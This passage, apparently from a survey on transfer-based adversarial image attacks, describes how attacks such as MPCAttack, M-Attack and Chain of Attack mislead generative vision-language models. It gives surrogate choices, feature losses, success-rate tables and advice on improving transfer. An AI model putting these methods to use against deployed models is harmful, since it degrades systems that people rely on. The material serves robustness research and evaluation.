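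Liang and Pun explain this by treating a surrogate with a transformation in front of it as a new model. Mild transformations produce models much like the surrogate, so a long run still overfits. Stronger ones produce a wider range of realistic models, but very strong ones produce models that don't behave like any real model and only add noise to the gradient. For almost every transformation and run length, success rose and then fell as the strength increased. The best strength generally grew with the number of steps, because a short run can't find a perturbation that works on a wide range of models.

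A comparison at default settings can favor an attack just because its defaults suit the run. For targeted BSR attacks using images made on ResNet-50, Liang and Pun's tuning raised the average success rate on eight classifiers from 20.2% to 34.1% after 200 steps. They chose the settings on a separate group of models, so the gain doesn't come from tuning on the models being attacked. Admix, which blends in a little of another picture, reached only 2.8% on the same task even after tuning.

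### Feature losses and mixed surrogates on generative VLMs

The best published attacks on generative VLMs depend heavily on feature losses and several surrogates. MPCAttack, introduced in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), combines three models trained in different ways: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images alone) and InternVL3-1B (a small generative VLM). It scales the feature vectors from each model to length 1 and joins them into one vector. The loss compares these joined vectors, pulling the adversarial image towards the target picture and away from the original.

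In the ablation, removing any of the three surrogates lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2, a newer model of the same type, also reduced transfer, while replacing InternVL3-1B with the 2-billion-parameter version improved it. Replacing DINOv2 with its successor made little difference. Optimising the joined vector worked markedly better than treating the three models separately, especially on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, one of the models that was harder to attack. Li and colleagues also mix text features into the CLIP part, and an intermediate mixture worked better than image features alone. The ablation doesn't vary the update rule, so it can't be used to compare BIM, PGD and momentum.

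Li and colleagues compared MPCAttack with four other targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. MPCAttack used a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 300 steps of 1/255, while the others kept their original settings. A language model scored how well the victim model's description of the adversarial image matched its description of the target image, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

| Targeted attack | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GLM-4.1V-9B |
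|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| AnyAttack | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| M-Attack | 17.3% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 31.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 20.0% | 72.3% | 63.8% | 38.3% |
| MPCAttack | 32.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 58.2% |

MPCAttack does best on InternVL3-8B, which is in the same family as its surrogate InternVL3-1B, and on LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, as its surrogates also do. Shared parts probably don't fully explain this, because M-Attack uses only CLIP surrogates and still does better on InternVL3-8B than on LLaVA-1.5.

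### When transfer fails

Chain of Attack and AnyAttack almost never produced the target, although both were designed for transfer to VLMs. When Xie and colleagues evaluated their Chain of Attack, it produced the target in 14.5% of trials on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.1% here. The image pairs, the judge and the criterion all differ, so this is not strictly a failed replication, but it does mean that an attack's success rate in one paper does not reliably predict its success rate in another.

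Untargeted attacks transferred better, but their success rates varied widely. On average, MPCAttack changed the meaning of the description in 92.1% of trials, M-Attack in 75.3% and Chain of Attack in 12.6%. Chain of Attack's rate on GLM-4.1V was 7.2%. Because there was no random-noise control, some of these low rates could reflect only harmless rewordings.

The strong attacks were also much less effective on Flickr30K. MPCAttack's targeted success fell from 63.3% to 29.5% on average, and from 32.5% to 5.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues suggest that the scoring is responsible. On Flickr30K, the judge compares the victim's answer with human captions, which may mention details the answer leaves out. That could explain lower targeted success, but it should make untargeted attacks look better, because a poor match with the original caption counts as a success. Chain of Attack's untargeted rate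 rose from 12.6% to 25.3%, but M-Attack's fell from 75.3% to 42.6% and MPCAttack's from 92.1% to 64.0%. The Flickr30K images therefore seem harder to attack. Results from ImageNet photographs, which usually show one main object, may not carry over to busier scenes.

Most of these attacks use an encoder to make the image, rather than a complete generative VLM. Malik and colleagues came closer to testing transfer between generative VLMs in the experiment described earlier, where they took images made on one version of LLaVA and tested them on versions with different encoders. Even within this one model family, transfer attacks did far less damage than white-box attacks, and the three versions with adversarially trained encoders kept caption scores above 90 under transfer at 8/255.

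A transfer rate may be low because the attack failed on its own surrogate, or because it succeeded there but did not carry over to the victim. An evaluator can tell these apart by reporting the surrogate's loss and success rate next to the victim's. If the attack barely changed the surrogate's loss, more steps or a better loss function may help. If it fooled the surrogate every time, more steps may make transfer worse, and the attacker would do better to change the transformations or the surrogates.
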